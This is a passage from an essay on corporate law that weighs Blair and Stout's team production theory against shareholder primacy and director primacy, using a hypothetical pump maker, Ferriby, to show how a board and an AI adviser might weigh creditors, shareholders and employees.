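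Blair and Stout call this tying shareholders' hands. It benefits shareholders as a class, including those who bought when the company first sold shares to the public, but someone who buys Ferriby shares after the machinists have trained still gains from closing the plant. The arrangement also does not bind the board, since directors who can choose to keep the plant can also choose to close it. A severance contract of the kind Easterbrook and Fischel recommend would bind both shareholders and the board. Blair and Stout answer that nobody can write such a contract for work that is complex, continuous and uncertain, and that a machinist can lose out in many ways besides dismissal.

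Blair and Stout describe the board as both a trustee for the corporation and its internal "court of appeals". Supervisors settle most disputes, but people who still disagree may take the matter to the next level, and ultimately to the board. Courts usually stay out of these disputes. A judge will enforce a machinist's employment contract, but won't decide how two departments should divide a bonus pool. Managers also know more about the dispute than a judge would, and can offer compromises that a judge can't, such as a larger office now and a raise next year.

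Much of the board's influence comes from disputes that are settled before they reach it. Its members may be badly informed or unpredictable, which gives the parties a reason to avoid its decision. On this view, hierarchy can serve the people at the bottom of it. Blair and Stout cite the economist Steven Cheung's account of labourers in pre-communist China who pulled boats upriver in teams and hired someone to whip any of them who slowed down.

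### What the theory does not promise

Blair and Stout limit their theory mainly to public companies with widely dispersed shares, because the board of a closely held company can't act independently of the few owners who choose it. Blair's grocery chain was closely held, so it is good evidence of the damage that fights over a joint surplus can do, but it offers little evidence of how an independent board handles them. Ferriby, with its dispersed outside investors, is closer to the kind of company the theory is meant for.

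Blair and Stout also call the arrangement second-best. They accept that directors with little money at stake may be lazy or careless, and that a board might waste half or more of what the team gains. If the board of Nell and Omar's pump business wasted half of their surplus of 4, they would still have 2 to share, whereas they would get nothing if Nell's ownership stopped them both from training. A good contract could achieve more, so the case for a board depends on how badly the alternatives work.

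Nor does the theory promise anyone a fair share. To keep a team together, each essential member needs only a little more than he or she could get elsewhere. Blair and Stout expect the rest to go partly to whoever has more political power. At Ferriby, the machinists would keep some of their rents under both SAFE and KEEP THE PLANT, and the creditors would be safe. The need to hold the team together therefore doesn't tell the board which to choose. (How it should weigh the members' interests is a question for the next stage of the theory.)

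Blair and Stout ask, "If directors are despots, why should they be benevolent?" They offer three reasons. Directors will lose their positions if important members leave and the team falls apart. The duty of loyalty stops directors from taking the surplus for themselves, much as charities, to attract donors, forbid their managers to share out the money. And social norms encourage people in positions of trust to behave well even when they would gain by betraying that trust.

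The threat to leave is weakest for the people who most need it. A machinist who has spent twenty years building skills specific to Ferriby loses more by resigning than one who arrived last month, so the board can treat the long-serving machinist worse before he quits. Market Basket's staff did badly hurt their company, but they did so by acting together in public, with customers on their side.

The ban on self-dealing is more dependable, though it covers only the crudest abuses. Directors must also be independent of managers to mediate between managers and everyone else. Blair and Stout concede that top executives have considerable influence over who joins the board, and suggest that shareholders' votes may be little more than a "thumb on the scale" to offset it. At Ferriby, Calder is a party to the disputes and also one of the five people who settle them.

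### Evidence from the powers of the board

Blair and Stout also claim that their theory explains American corporate law better than shareholder primacy does. Most of their evidence consists of rules that restrict shareholders. But supporters of shareholder primacy can often reply that such a rule leaves shareholders better off overall, and the rule favours the team theory only if that explanation fails.

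Shareholders can't give the board orders. The law professor Robert Clark explained this rule as a way of avoiding waste and duplication in large organisations. Another law professor, Jeffrey Gordon, argued that it prevents the trouble that voting causes among shareholders with different aims. Blair and Stout reply that directors may ignore even a unanimous shareholder resolution, although shareholders who all agree have no conflict for the rule to prevent.

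The rule that directors may refuse even a unanimous instruction from shareholders is the team-production account's best legal evidence, because it is the hardest to explain as a way of saving effort or expense. It is still not decisive, since shareholders who all agreed could elect new directors at the next opportunity, and the rule would mostly delay them rather than stop them. A rule with no exceptions is also easier to apply than one that requires a court to check whether every shareholder really agreed and understood the decision.

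Companies' charters offer another test of the team theory. Blair and Stout cite a study by Robert Daines and Michael Klausner of companies going public. When these companies changed directors' legal rights and responsibilities in their charters, they generally made directors more independent of shareholders. Founders who insist on terms that investors dislike should get less for their shares, so they presumably expect something in return. That could be the trust of employees and managers, as the team theory predicts, or greater security in their own jobs, but the charters alone don't show which.

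### Evidence from lawsuits

In a derivative suit, the damages go to the company. Blair and Stout argue that paying them directly to shareholders would work like a dividend, taking money from a business on which creditors and employees also depend. The rival explanation is that no single shareholder would pay for a case that benefits all of them, so the law lets one sue on behalf of all and gives the damages to the company, in which they all hold shares.

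When Ferriby recovers $500,000 for Calder's worthless machine, both the shareholder-primacy and team-production explanations fit. The bank was going to be paid anyway, so the value of the shares rises by about $500,000. The explanations differ only when the company can't pay its debts. If Ferriby were worth $5 million and owed $6 million, creditors would get the whole $500,000. Paying the recovery to the company then looks more like a rule for the team than one for shareholders. But it may also benefit shareholders, because lenders who know that shareholders can't take such awards for themselves may charge less interest.

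Shareholders must approach the board before suing, and a committee of independent directors may be able to end a case they have already begun. For Blair and Stout, these obstacles protect directors, as mediators, from pressure by one group. The obstacles also protect shareholders, who would otherwise bear the cost of weak lawsuits.

Blair and Stout say that if every member of the team could sue, each would threaten to do so to extract concessions, and the disputes that the board exists to prevent would move to court. They therefore argue that one group should sue on behalf of all. Shareholders usually suit this role, but not when a company is failing and they are tempted to gamble, so the right to sue should pass to creditors at or even before insolvency. Blair and Stout found support for a transfer before insolvency in Allen's MGM decision, but *Gheewalla* later ruled that out.

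When a company becomes insolvent, the right to sue for breach of the directors' duties passes to creditors. This is consistent with the team theory, but it also follows the order in which investors get paid, which is how the Delaware judges explained it. Machinists lose their firm-specific investment when a company fails, yet they never have this right. Blair and Stout can explain why a single group should hold it, but they have more difficulty explaining why it passes from one group of financial investors to another as a company fails, and never to employees.

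### Evidence from directors' duties

Blair and Stout point out that directors are liable mainly for conduct that harms the whole team, such as self-dealing or taking business opportunities that belong to the company. A ban on such conduct fits any account of the corporate interest.

Decisions that benefit several groups at once are better evidence. Suppose Ferriby's board buys an unrelated business to make profits steadier. Investors with hundreds of holdings gain nothing, because they have already spread their risk. But lenders and machinists are safer, and the directors' jobs are more secure. Courts generally treat such a decision as a business judgment. Blair and Stout argue that judges tolerate the directors' private benefit because other members of the team also gain. They say the same of a board that gives a union generous terms to avoid conflict.

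The rival explanation for the business judgment rule is that judges are poor at business and that directors who feared lawsuits would become too cautious, which would hurt shareholders most of all. This has the advantage of also explaining why the rule protects a board that closes the workshop and raises the dividend just as fully as one that keeps the workshop open. The rule therefore shows that directors may favour machinists in many decisions, but not that the law gives directors this freedom for the machinists' sake.

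To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases in which directors admit to putting someone else ahead of shareholders. Under the team theory, that admission should not hurt their defense. Yet Henry Ford lost in 1919, and craigslist's founders lost part of their case in 2010. Neither case clearly refutes the theory, because it concerns widely held companies and both of these were closely held. But Blair and Stout also have no recent Delaware decision to cite that lets the board of a widely held company openly sacrifice shareholders' interests.

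### Evidence from votes

Only shareholders elect directors, which seems to conflict with a theory that places the board above every group. Blair and Stout answer that in a large public company the vote is "virtually meaningless". An investor with a few shares has no reason to study the candidates. The board nominates them and spends the company's money asking for votes, so in practice "boards elect themselves". On mergers and most other fundamental changes, shareholders can only accept or refuse what the board proposes.

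Cost savings can also explain this arrangement. Small investors may be content to leave control with the board and keep their votes for emergencies, such as a merger at a terrible price. Blair and Stout accept that votes protect shareholders in this way, so they have to explain why only shareholders should have that protection.

One of their explanations is that shareholders mostly want the same thing, a higher share price, so a shareholder vote involves less bargaining for private advantage than a vote by the whole team would. They add that the share price is often a fair, though imperfect, guide to how much the whole team is producing. At Ferriby it is a poor guide for choosing among the three plans, because GAMBLE has the highest equity value and the lowest team total.

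Their other explanation is that votes make up for shareholders' weak position. Lenders negotiate with the company and employees deal with it every day, but a small shareholder has hardly any way to influence it except by voting. This is plausible for someone with 1,000 Ferriby shares but less so for a pension fund with a large block. Blair and Stout themselves observe that the growth of such funds in the 1980s made it easier for investors to act together and claim a larger part of companies' gains. If they are right, shareholders' power depends on who owns the shares, and a board that is independent in one decade may be much less so in the next.

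### The theory as a kind of contract

Critics of shareholder primacy often want employees to have seats on the board or the right to sue directors. Blair and Stout oppose such reforms, at least as a way of protecting firm-specific investments, because a board that had to obey either employees or shareholders could not mediate. Keay's accountability council would worry them for the same reason, since workers would choose half its members.

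Blair and Stout share Easterbrook and Fischel's contractual view of the firm, in which a company is a web of voluntary arrangements between people who expect to gain from them. The two pairs disagree about what those people would choose. Blair and Stout argue that the parties should use contracts where they can write good ones, but that rational investors, managers and workers would otherwise agree to obey a board. They compare this agreement to the *pactum subjectionis*, the supposed pact by which medieval subjects accepted the authority of a king.

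The comparison is apt, but it may weaken Blair and Stout's case, because few medieval subjects negotiated with their king. Similarly, a machinist who takes a job at Ferriby agrees to a wage but probably never sees the company's charter. Clark had already objected that contractual theorists use the word "contract" so broadly that it covers almost any voluntary social arrangement. Blair and Stout concede that it might be more informative to call companies substitutes for contracts, but they maintain that people join because they expect to do better inside than outside.

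That kind of consent can justify giving the board the power to decide, but it gives little guidance on what the board should decide. The machinist and the investor have both agreed to a procedure, and neither has been promised a particular share of the results. Either could lose the argument over the workshop without anyone breaking the agreement.

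## What the team's joint interest is and who sets the weights

Blair and Stout describe the board's aim in two ways. In one passage, they say the board should use its control to maximise "the joint welfare of the team as a whole". They also call the corporate interest a "joint welfare function" of the people who make firm-specific investments and accept the board's mediation. Such a function combines every member's gains and losses into one ranking of decisions. Elsewhere, they say the directors' job is to balance competing interests in a way that "keeps everyone happy enough that the productive coalition stays together".

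A board could keep the team's essential members from leaving and still fail to maximise the team's joint interest. If its only job is to keep them, it can stop looking for better plans once none of them is about to leave, whereas a board that has to maximise must keep looking.

The law professor William Bratton thinks the first description, with its talk of maximising, was "a momentary and forgivable lapse". In *Team Production Revisited* (2021), he argues that nobody running a real business knows when they are maximising its wealth, so no sensible director would promise to do it. He prefers Blair and Stout's more modest statement that boards protect the investments of team members. But Blair and Stout repeat the first description in their article's abstract, where they write that directors "should seek to maximize the joint welfare of all the firm's stakeholders". Bratton himself treats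 joint welfare as the theory's working objective a few pages before he calls it a lapse.

### Weights that nobody has supplied

To maximise joint welfare, a board has to know how much a dollar to one member counts against a dollar to another. Blair and Stout give no weights. Ferriby's three plans show how much depends on them:

| Weights | SAFE | GAMBLE | KEEP THE PLANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | 110 | 100 | **120** |
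| An employee's dollar counts for 0.3 | **103** | 96.5 | 102.5 |
| A shareholder's dollar counts for 2 | 150 | **160** | 155 |

If *w* is the weight on employees and the other weights stay at 1, SAFE scores 100 + 10*w* and KEEP THE PLANT scores 95 + 25*w*, so SAFE scores highest whenever *w* is below one third. If *s* is the weight on shareholders and the others stay at 1, GAMBLE scores 40 + 60*s* and KEEP THE PLANT scores 85 + 35*s*, so GAMBLE scores highest whenever *s* is above 1.8. Anyone who can choose the weights can therefore make any of the three plans the team's choice without changing the estimates.

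Calder could easily find reasons. She could say that machinists who already earn more than the market rate need less consideration, or that shareholders deserve extra weight because nobody guarantees them anything. If she wanted to keep the plant, she could say that an extra dollar does more for a machinist than for a wealthy investor. These are all respectable arguments, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them.

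Economists have a good argument for counting every dollar equally, which is that the plan with the largest total can always leave everyone better off if the winners compensate the losers. KEEP THE PLANT gives the machinists 15 more than SAFE and the shareholders 5 less. If the machinists took a pay cut of 10, they would have 15 instead of the 10 they get under SAFE, and the shareholders would have 45 instead of 40. Without the pay cut, the shareholders lose 5, and they may reasonably ask why a payment that nobody made should count in favour of the plan.

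Equal weights would at least give an AI a definite target. But Blair and Stout did not adopt that rule, which comes from the economics of efficiency, so Ferriby would have to adopt it.

### Dividing a surplus of 12

Under the second description of its task, the board needs no weights because it only has to ensure that each essential member gets enough to stay. Blair and Stout accept that, beyond this minimum, "any number of possible allocations among groups is possible". Economists have developed several ways of choosing among them.

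Suppose a water utility offers Ferriby a special order. It would bring in 12 more than the people involved could earn elsewhere, but only if shareholders supply the money, Calder's managers run the job and the machinists build the pumps. Here are three ways to share the 12:

| Method | Shareholders | Managers | Machinists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki's model, with shareholders twice as powerful as machinists | 8 | 0 | 4 |
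| Nash bargaining solution | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Blair and Stout cite Masahiko Aoki's 1984 book *The Co-operative Game Theory of the Firm*, which treats managers as mediators between the suppliers of finance and the suppliers of labour. In their summary, management divides the rents between these two groups according to their relative power. In the example, the managers draw their usual salaries for mediating and take none of the 12.

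John Nash's 1950 solution starts from what each party would have if negotiations failed. It picks the division that gives the largest product of the parties' gains over those fallbacks. If everyone's fallback is zero and an extra dollar is worth the same to each party, three parties dividing 12 get 4 each, because 4 × 4 × 4 is 64 and any other division gives less. A split of 6, 3 and 3, for example, gives 54.

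Lloyd Shapley's value, from 1953, gives each group the average of what it adds when it joins the job, taken over every order in which the three groups could join one at a time. If the managers could make 6 with the help of either other group, and the shareholders and machinists could make nothing without the managers, then the managers add nothing when they arrive first, 6 when they arrive second and 12 when they arrive last. Their average is 6, and each of the other groups averages 3.

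Each method gives a precise answer once it has its inputs, but insiders supply many of them. If the shareholders and machinists could in fact make 6 without Calder's managers, every group's Shapley value would be 4. The managers could raise theirs to 6 by persuading everyone that the job can't go ahead without them. Under Nash's solution, they could also get 6 by claiming to have other work worth 3 if the talks fail, because they would receive that 3 first and then a third of the remaining 9.

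Blair and Stout's minimum is looser than any of these methods. A split of 10 for shareholders and 1 for each of the other groups would meet it, since nobody could do better by leaving alone. But the managers and machinists could leave together and make 6 instead of 2, so a careful board would have to consider alliances as well as individual resignations. Maximising joint welfare with equal weights doesn't help choose between these divisions, because they all add up to 12.

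Blair and Stout argue that political power settles much of the rest, and they illustrate this with American economic history. Employees received 68.5% of national income in 1959 and 73.2% two decades later, while the Dow Jones index of leading shares was slightly lower at the end of 1982 than at the end of 1965. By the end of 1997 the index had risen about ninefold, and employees had done less well. Blair and Stout attribute this change to unions weakening as large investors grew stronger. They add that these forces "may well shift back again".

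This is a plausible account of why boards changed course. But an AI instructed to follow it would favour employees in 1975 and shareholders in 1995, even if the company and its choices were the same. The instruction would also give each group a reason to spend money on gaining power, although Blair and Stout introduced the mediating board partly to prevent fights over the surplus.

### Who is on the team

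The choice of team members can matter as much as the choice of weights. Blair and Stout say that the team includes shareholders, executives and rank-and-file employees, and that it may also include creditors in particular cases, or the local community if a company has strong ties to one place. Their test is whether a group has made a firm-specific investment. For example, a lender may have spent money researching the company, or a town may have built roads or schools to meet the company's needs.

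Suppose that a foundry already makes castings for Ferriby on machines that suit no other customer. Under SAFE, it would take over the workshop's manufacturing and earn a rent of 12. Suppose too that Ferriby's home town would be 5 better off under KEEP THE PLANT than under the other plans. With every dollar counting equally, the team's choice depends on who belongs to it:

| Members of the team | SAFE | GAMBLE | KEEP THE PLANT |
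|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, employees and creditors | 110 | 100 | **120** |
| Shareholders and creditors | **100** | 95 | 95 |
| Shareholders and employees | 50 | **65** | 60 |
| Shareholders, employees, creditors and the foundry | **122** | 100 | 120 |
| All of these and the town | 122 | 100 | **125** |

The third row is the most awkward for the theory. Blair and Stout are surest that shareholders, employees and executives belong to the team. A board that counted only shareholders and employees would choose GAMBLE, which has the lowest total once creditors are included, because they bear an average loss of 25.

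Bratton doubts that a long-term lender is a typical team member, since its contract is nearly complete and it can force the company to pay. He thinks a supplier of specialised goods, or a customer who depends on the company for years, might have a better claim. That would include the foundry and exclude the bank. But the bank's contract does not protect it from GAMBLE, where excluding creditors changes the decision, so the reason for excluding them fails there.

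Bratton says that membership beyond the core members depends on the facts and that the board should decide it. He thinks Blair and Stout were right to leave the question open. That may be sensible for directors who will meet cases nobody foresaw, but an AI told to serve "the team" would have to take its list of members from the board, where Calder has a seat.

Executives are undisputed members of the team, so their own gains count toward its interest, a difficulty the other accounts of the corporate interest do not have. If Calder expected SAFE to bring her 11 more in future pay than she could earn elsewhere, the team's total for SAFE would rise from 110 to 121 and overtake KEEP THE PLANT. The duty of loyalty would still stop her from selling Ferriby a worthless machine. But an AI applying the theory faithfully would have to count her ordinary pay, because such pay is one of the rents the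 team exists to share.

### Whether public companies need a mediator

Another critic, Alan Meese, argues in *The team production theory of corporate law* that the theory does not explain what is special about public companies. He points out that people throughout economic life make investments tied to one relationship and risk exploitation. A bookkeeper who has spent ten years learning the habits of a family firm is in much the same position as a Ferriby machinist. Yet Blair and Stout concede that partnerships and closely held companies do without a mediating board. Meese finds no evidence in their work that people in public companies are especially vulnerable, and he thinks some features of public companies protect participants better.

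Blair and Stout partly anticipated this. They argue that a business will tend to stay private when one person's contribution matters much more than anyone else's, or when the parties can easily write contracts. Founders may go public when they need outside investors or professional managers to commit a great deal to the business. On this view, the mediating board is a choice that suits only some teams.

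Some of Bratton's evidence supports Meese. Start-ups backed by venture capital depend heavily on teamwork, but the founder's side and the investors usually split the board seats, sometimes with one nominally independent director to break ties. In management buyouts, where executives and a financial backer buy out the public shareholders, the new owners have often cut staff severely while still selling the same products. That suggests keeping the team together may matter less than Blair and Stout think. Bratton still considers their theory a necessary companion to the usual focus on agency costs, because each deals with a gap in corporate contracts that the other neglects.

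In *Measuring the Domain of Mediating Hierarchy*, Coates (1999) argued that the theory of the board as mediator clearly did not fit a significant number of public companies, because either managers or a single shareholder dominated them. He thought it probably did not fit companies exposed to takeovers either. Ferriby may also be a poor fit, because its chief executive sits on the board and owns a tenth of the shares.

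The figures may have changed since then. Gubler, in *Testing the Normative Desirability of the Mediating Hierarch*, replied that Coates wrote before the reforms that followed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made boards more independent. Bratton's research on large, medium and small listed companies found that independent directors held a large majority of seats at almost all of them. But Blair and Stout's account requires more than independence from managers. A director with no ties to Calder can still depend on shareholders for re-election, and may hold shares.

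In *New Game Plan or Business as Usual?* (2000), David Millon doubted that the theory would change much for employees, because a board that responds to team members' bargaining power will mostly help those who already have it. Blair and Stout can accurately answer that they never promised a fair division, but the theory then loses much of its appeal to people who want companies to treat workers better. Millon still considered their article one of the most important on corporate law in twenty-five years, in a 2014 passage that Cheffins and Williams quote in *Team Production Theory Across the Waves*.

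### The right judge with the wrong rule

Gubler himself thinks Blair and Stout are right that American law gives the decision to an independent board, but wrong that the law requires the board to serve the whole team. Delaware's judges tell directors to seek profit for shareholders, though they rarely enforce this.

Gubler believes that directors follow the rule anyway. Companies pay executives in shares, which probably influences them more than the threat of a lawsuit. Lawyers in New York and Delaware regularly remind boards of their duties, and a company that neglects its share price may attract a takeover bid. He also cites a common explanation of the 2008 financial crisis, that bank executives took excessive risks because they cared too much about shareholders' profits. That example helps explain how directors behave, but it gives little reason to favor the rule.

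Bratton describes a hypothetical case close to Ferriby's. A manufacturer of a premium product employs skilled workers, and one of its technicians invents a machine that can do most of their work. Using it would let the company dismiss half the workers and double its share price. The managers suppress the invention out of loyalty to the staff, until a whistleblower tells a shareholder's lawyer. Bratton predicts that a court would find the board in breach of duty. But if the product made up only a tenth of a larger business, he thinks the managers could win by saying they acted for the sake of employee relations across the company.

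He admits that his prediction counts against Blair and Stout, though he thinks only a little. It also means that a board that wants to protect employees has a reason to record a different motive. An AI that inferred the company's weights from its board papers would then be learning from explanations the directors had written for a judge.

Gubler nevertheless thinks that some companies might do best with an independent board and a duty to the whole firm. He proposes testing this by looking at limited liability companies (LLCs), which Delaware allows to contract out of the shareholder-profit rule, though it does not allow corporations to do so. If the founders of publicly traded LLCs often chose Blair and Stout's combination, that would be evidence of its value, and perhaps a reason to let corporations choose it too.

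Mohsen Manesh, whose research Gubler cites, found that about half of publicly traded LLCs and limited partnerships had removed their directors' fiduciary duties entirely. That doesn't settle the question, because founders might remove the duties to help employees or to help themselves. An LLC that kept the ban on self-dealing and told its directors to serve every stakeholder would be clearer evidence. But finding few such LLCs would be weak evidence about manufacturers, since Gubler notes that most publicly traded LLCs are investment firms, with few conflicts between shareholders and anyone else.

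Stephen Bainbridge, who defends both strong boards and shareholder primacy, warns that directors who are allowed to consider other groups may misuse that permission. Gubler finds it odd to trust directors with almost every decision but distrust them deeply when they consider the good of the whole firm. Bainbridge's position is more consistent than it looks, because someone can trust directors to do a task and still want the task defined. The weighting figures support his worry, since directors at Ferriby who were allowed to consider everyone, with no set weights, could choose any of the three plans.

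### When shareholders became stronger

Blair and Stout's theory assumes that shareholders' votes give them little control over the board. Fifteen years after the theory appeared, Brian Cheffins thought that hedge funds had made this assumption out of date (*The Team Production Model as a Paradigm*, 2014). These investment funds would buy a stake in a company they thought was doing badly, then press it to pay out cash, sell a division or put itself up for sale. Cheffins reports that they ran campaigns at more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies between 2009 and 2014. In 2013 they won at least a partial victory in 60% of the board elections they forced to a vote. They gained seats at 18 American companies through those votes, and won seats through settlements another 72 times.

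Winning in court did not always protect a board from activists. In 2014 a Delaware judge upheld a measure that the auction house Sotheby's had adopted to limit the size of activists' holdings. Sotheby's then gave the hedge fund Third Point the three board seats it wanted, partly because an influential adviser to shareholders had backed the fund. Cheffins calls hedge-fund activism an "inconvenient truth" for team-production theory, since directors who might have mediated now have a strong reason to put shareholders first. Many boards were making the changes activists wanted before any activist targeted them.

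Bratton accepts that activists have made shareholders' votes matter much more than Blair and Stout believed. He thinks their team-production theory survives because a successful activist usually leaves the independent board in place and works through it. The directors still mediate, but they are more likely to agree with shareholders. He adds that if boards now favour quick payouts over long-term investment, a theory about protecting investment is more useful than before.

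His defence preserves the board's position at the top of the company but gives less support to the idea that the board balances the interests below it. If a board is mediating both when it gives workers generous terms and when it cuts their jobs to please a hedge fund, then "mediating" describes where the decision takes place, not what a good decision would be.

Experience in Britain suggests that boards can remain central even where shareholders have strong legal rights. Stout called the country "a shareholder paradise", but Cheffins and Williams find that boards there still play the leading part in running companies, which they attribute partly to arrangements that companies and investors have made for themselves. This finding supports Blair and Stout's claim that the board decides. It gives much less support to their claim that the goal is joint welfare, because section 172 still requires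 British directors to promote the company's success for its shareholders.

### What boards have done with the freedom to choose

Constituency statutes let many American boards weigh the interests of groups other than shareholders. If Ferriby moved to one of the more permissive states, its board could choose a bid of 95 from a buyer who would keep the workshop over a bid of 100 from one who would close it, which a Delaware board could not do. That choice would cost shareholders 5 and save the machinists 15.

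In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied how directors use the freedom that constituency statutes give them to consider interests other than shareholders'. They collected the terms of more than a hundred deals from the previous two decades in which a private-equity firm agreed to buy a company covered by such a statute. Private-equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy companies and often cut costs afterwards, so employees and existing creditors had reason to worry.

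The three scholars found that the companies' leaders had used their bargaining power to obtain gains for shareholders, executives and themselves as directors, but very little for anyone else. Where an agreement did include protection for other groups, it was mostly cosmetic or had no practical effect. The scholars considered several explanations and thought the most likely was that corporate leaders have no incentive to protect stakeholders beyond what helps shareholders. At Ferriby, Calder's tenth of the shares would earn her $50,000 more from the higher bid, before counting any bonus for completing the sale.

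The study covers only sales that boards agreed to, so it would miss a board that refused a buyer to protect its employees. Defenders of the team theory can also argue that a sale is the worst time to test it, because directors who are about to leave no longer need to hold the team together. Blair and Stout themselves treat the sale of control as a special case.

That defence is weaker than it seems. A machinist deciding whether to spend years learning Ferriby's designs has to consider what will happen if someone buys the company, because that is when the workshop is most likely to close. If directors protect the team only while they expect to stay, they can't give the machinist much of the assurance that the theory relies on.

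Evidence from companies that are not for sale is more favourable to constituency statutes. Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk, in *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (2016), found that companies produced more patents after their states passed these statutes, and that other inventors cited those patents more often. This fits Blair and Stout's claim that people will commit more to a company when its board can protect them. But many states passed other takeover defences in the same period, so the effect of one law is hard to isolate. Patent counts also don't measure how much of the extra value went to the people who made the inventions.

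## Who decides what serves the corporation, and what an AI can be told

Most boards have wide freedom to favor one group over another even without a constituency statute, because courts rarely overrule a board's view of what serves the company. This holds whichever account of the corporate interest the law adopts.

Suppose Ferriby's directors are well informed, have no personal stake and choose KEEP THE PLANT, and a shareholder sues. The board would probably win in Delaware, Britain, Canada or Germany, because courts there leave directors room for judgment. It would probably also win if it had chosen SAFE, and in Delaware if it had chosen GAMBLE.

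*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares four ways in which common-law countries have written the duty into statute, ranging from shareholder primacy to "stakeholder value". The article describes the duty as flexible but "rarely enforced", and finds that employees have exceptionally little chance of enforcing it.

Lawyers distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is what a court will check. A judge who upholds KEEP THE PLANT has decided only that the board was entitled to choose it. An AI that tried to learn the corporate interest from such judgments would instead learn what courts allow directors to do, and would approve all three plans.

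### Shareholders' wealth and directors' power

Stephen Bainbridge builds this deference into a theory he calls director primacy. In this theory, the corporation's purpose is to increase shareholders' wealth, but the board decides how to do so and is not simply the shareholders' agent.

His argument for the board draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who compared decisions by consensus with decisions by authority. Consensus works when people have the same information and want the same thing. Ferriby's three hundred outside investors know different things about the business, and some want cash sooner than others, so it is more efficient to let five people decide.

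Arrow also saw that somebody has to be able to correct the people in charge, but that a reviewer who re-examines every decision ends up making the decisions. Bainbridge concludes that courts should leave a board alone unless there is evidence of something like fraud or self-dealing, even though some bad decisions will then stand.

Blair and Stout give the board the same power as Bainbridge does, but a different goal. Under Bainbridge's theory, an AI would warn the directors that KEEP THE PLANT leaves shareholders 25 worse off on average than GAMBLE. Under Blair and Stout's, it would warn them that GAMBLE costs the team 20. In both cases, the AI would carry out the plan it had warned against if the directors still chose it.

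### Whether judges' reasons apply to an AI

Most of the reasons for deferring to boards concern the position of judges. Judges know little about business, for example, but an AI that handles Ferriby's orders, invoices and test results may know more about the company's costs than some of the directors do, so ignorance is a poor reason for it to defer. Judges also hear about a decision after it has gone wrong, when the risk looks more obvious than it did at the time, whereas an AI can comment before the board votes.

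Liability might also make directors too cautious. Suppose a project costs Ferriby $200,000 and has an even chance of bringing in $600,000 or nothing, for an average gain of $100,000. A director with 1% of the shares would gain $4,000 from a success, but if a court could make her pay the $200,000 lost in a failure, she would vote against the project. An AI can't order anyone to pay damages, but its written warnings might become evidence against directors who ignored them, which could lead some boards not to ask for its opinion.

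Arrow's point about reviewers applies more strongly to an AI than to a court, because a judge might see one dispute about Ferriby in twenty years, while an AI could check every contract. If the AI could block any plan it expected to lower firm value, it would in effect be running the company, and the shareholders could not vote it out. This gives it good reason to let the board decide which risks to take. It also gives it a reason to follow Calder on matters the board has left to her, but not when she goes beyond them.

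An AI that defers to the board can still speak up. A court may not check until years later whether directors met the conditions of the business judgment rule, such as being informed. If the new pump's chance of success is 53% in Calder's paper but 50% in the engineers' files, an AI could tell the directors before they vote. It would need a way to reach them without going through her office.

### What every account forbids

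The three accounts agree about some conduct. An executive may not take the company's money or business opportunities without the informed approval of people who have no stake in the deal. An executive also may not mislead the board, which has to make the decision under all three accounts.

The law also forbids crime for profit, whatever the company's goal. This limit comes from outside the accounts, which do not explain it. If Ferriby could save $500,000 by dumping solvent in a river, and nobody was likely to find out, its shareholders, lenders and machinists might all be better off.

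A simple test captures much of the agreement. It rejects a plan if another available plan is at least as good for every group and better for one. Here are the three plans again, in units of $100,000, with a fourth in which Ferriby chooses SAFE and also buys Calder's worthless machine:

| Plan | Creditors | Shareholders | Employees | Calder's gain as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
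| SAFE and the machine | 60 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| GAMBLE | 35 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| KEEP THE PLANT | 60 | 35 | 25 | 0 |

The test rejects buying the machine if the last column is left out, because the purchase is then worse than plain SAFE for shareholders and better for nobody. It no longer does so once the column is included, because Calder gains what the shareholders lose. Blair and Stout's team total, which includes executives' gains, is 110 with or without the purchase, so ruling it out on their account requires the duty of loyalty.

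The test rejects none of the three original plans. SAFE is better for shareholders than KEEP THE PLANT but worse for employees, while GAMBLE is the best of the three for shareholders and the worst for everyone else. The accounts therefore agree about theft but do not settle the future of the workshop.

### Writing the goal down

Armour and Eidenmüller expected such questions to replace agency costs as the main problem once algorithms managed companies. They argued that an algorithm simply optimises its goal, in neither good nor bad faith, so someone must choose that goal and settle conflicts between goals. They thought this would be easier in countries where companies have a single financial target, such as shareholder value, than where directors must serve several groups.

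Armour and Eidenmüller used German law as their example of the harder case. A human board can work with the vague duty that German law imposes, but the designer of an algorithm has to decide how much the share price matters, over what period, which other goals count, how to measure them and which limits apply. Armour and Eidenmüller doubted that lawmakers would or should give an algorithm the discretion that directors now have, partly because an algorithm would rigidly pursue even a very one-sided goal. They asked whether the public would want a company without human managers to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its share price in the short term.

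They proposed that the founders of such a company should declare, when registering it, that its goals fall within a permitted range. If the company later left that range, the state would dissolve it. This would give outsiders a written goal to check, which most corporate charters don't provide. Legislatures would have to define the range, so part of the argument about the corporate interest would move to them from boardrooms.

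A single financial target is easier to write down than a list of groups, but someone still has to choose the target. Equity value leads Ferriby to GAMBLE, and firm value leads it to SAFE. The choice also matters in Armour and Eidenmüller's example of a taxi business. If the owner puts each self-driving cab into a separate company with few assets, the people it injures may find nothing to collect, and an algorithm that maximised shareholder value would have no reason to count their losses.

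The agency problem also remains. Armour and Eidenmüller recognised that automation gives new discretion to the people who set up and test the systems. Fewer people would have such discretion, but their choices could affect the whole company. Calder, for example, might lose her influence over a hundred individual purchasing decisions but help choose the formula used to make them.

They also assume that the algorithm has a precise mathematical goal. Current AI models usually receive instructions in ordinary language and have to interpret them, so a company can give one a goal as vague as the German duty. The model will still produce an answer, and the company may not notice that the model has chosen how much weight to give each interest.

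The law might one day allow a company to operate without directors. Armour and Eidenmüller point out that the Cayman Islands do not require directors to be natural persons, and that on one reading of Delaware's statute a charter could eliminate the board. Such a company would have no board to correct a badly chosen goal.

### A private adviser for the chief executive

AI can also change a board's position without any change of directors. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025; revised August 2026) presents an economic model of a chief executive who can consult an AI privately and at almost no cost. If she finds a possible deal and can't assess it herself, she can ask the board for help, but asking suggests that she is not very able and makes the board more likely to replace her.

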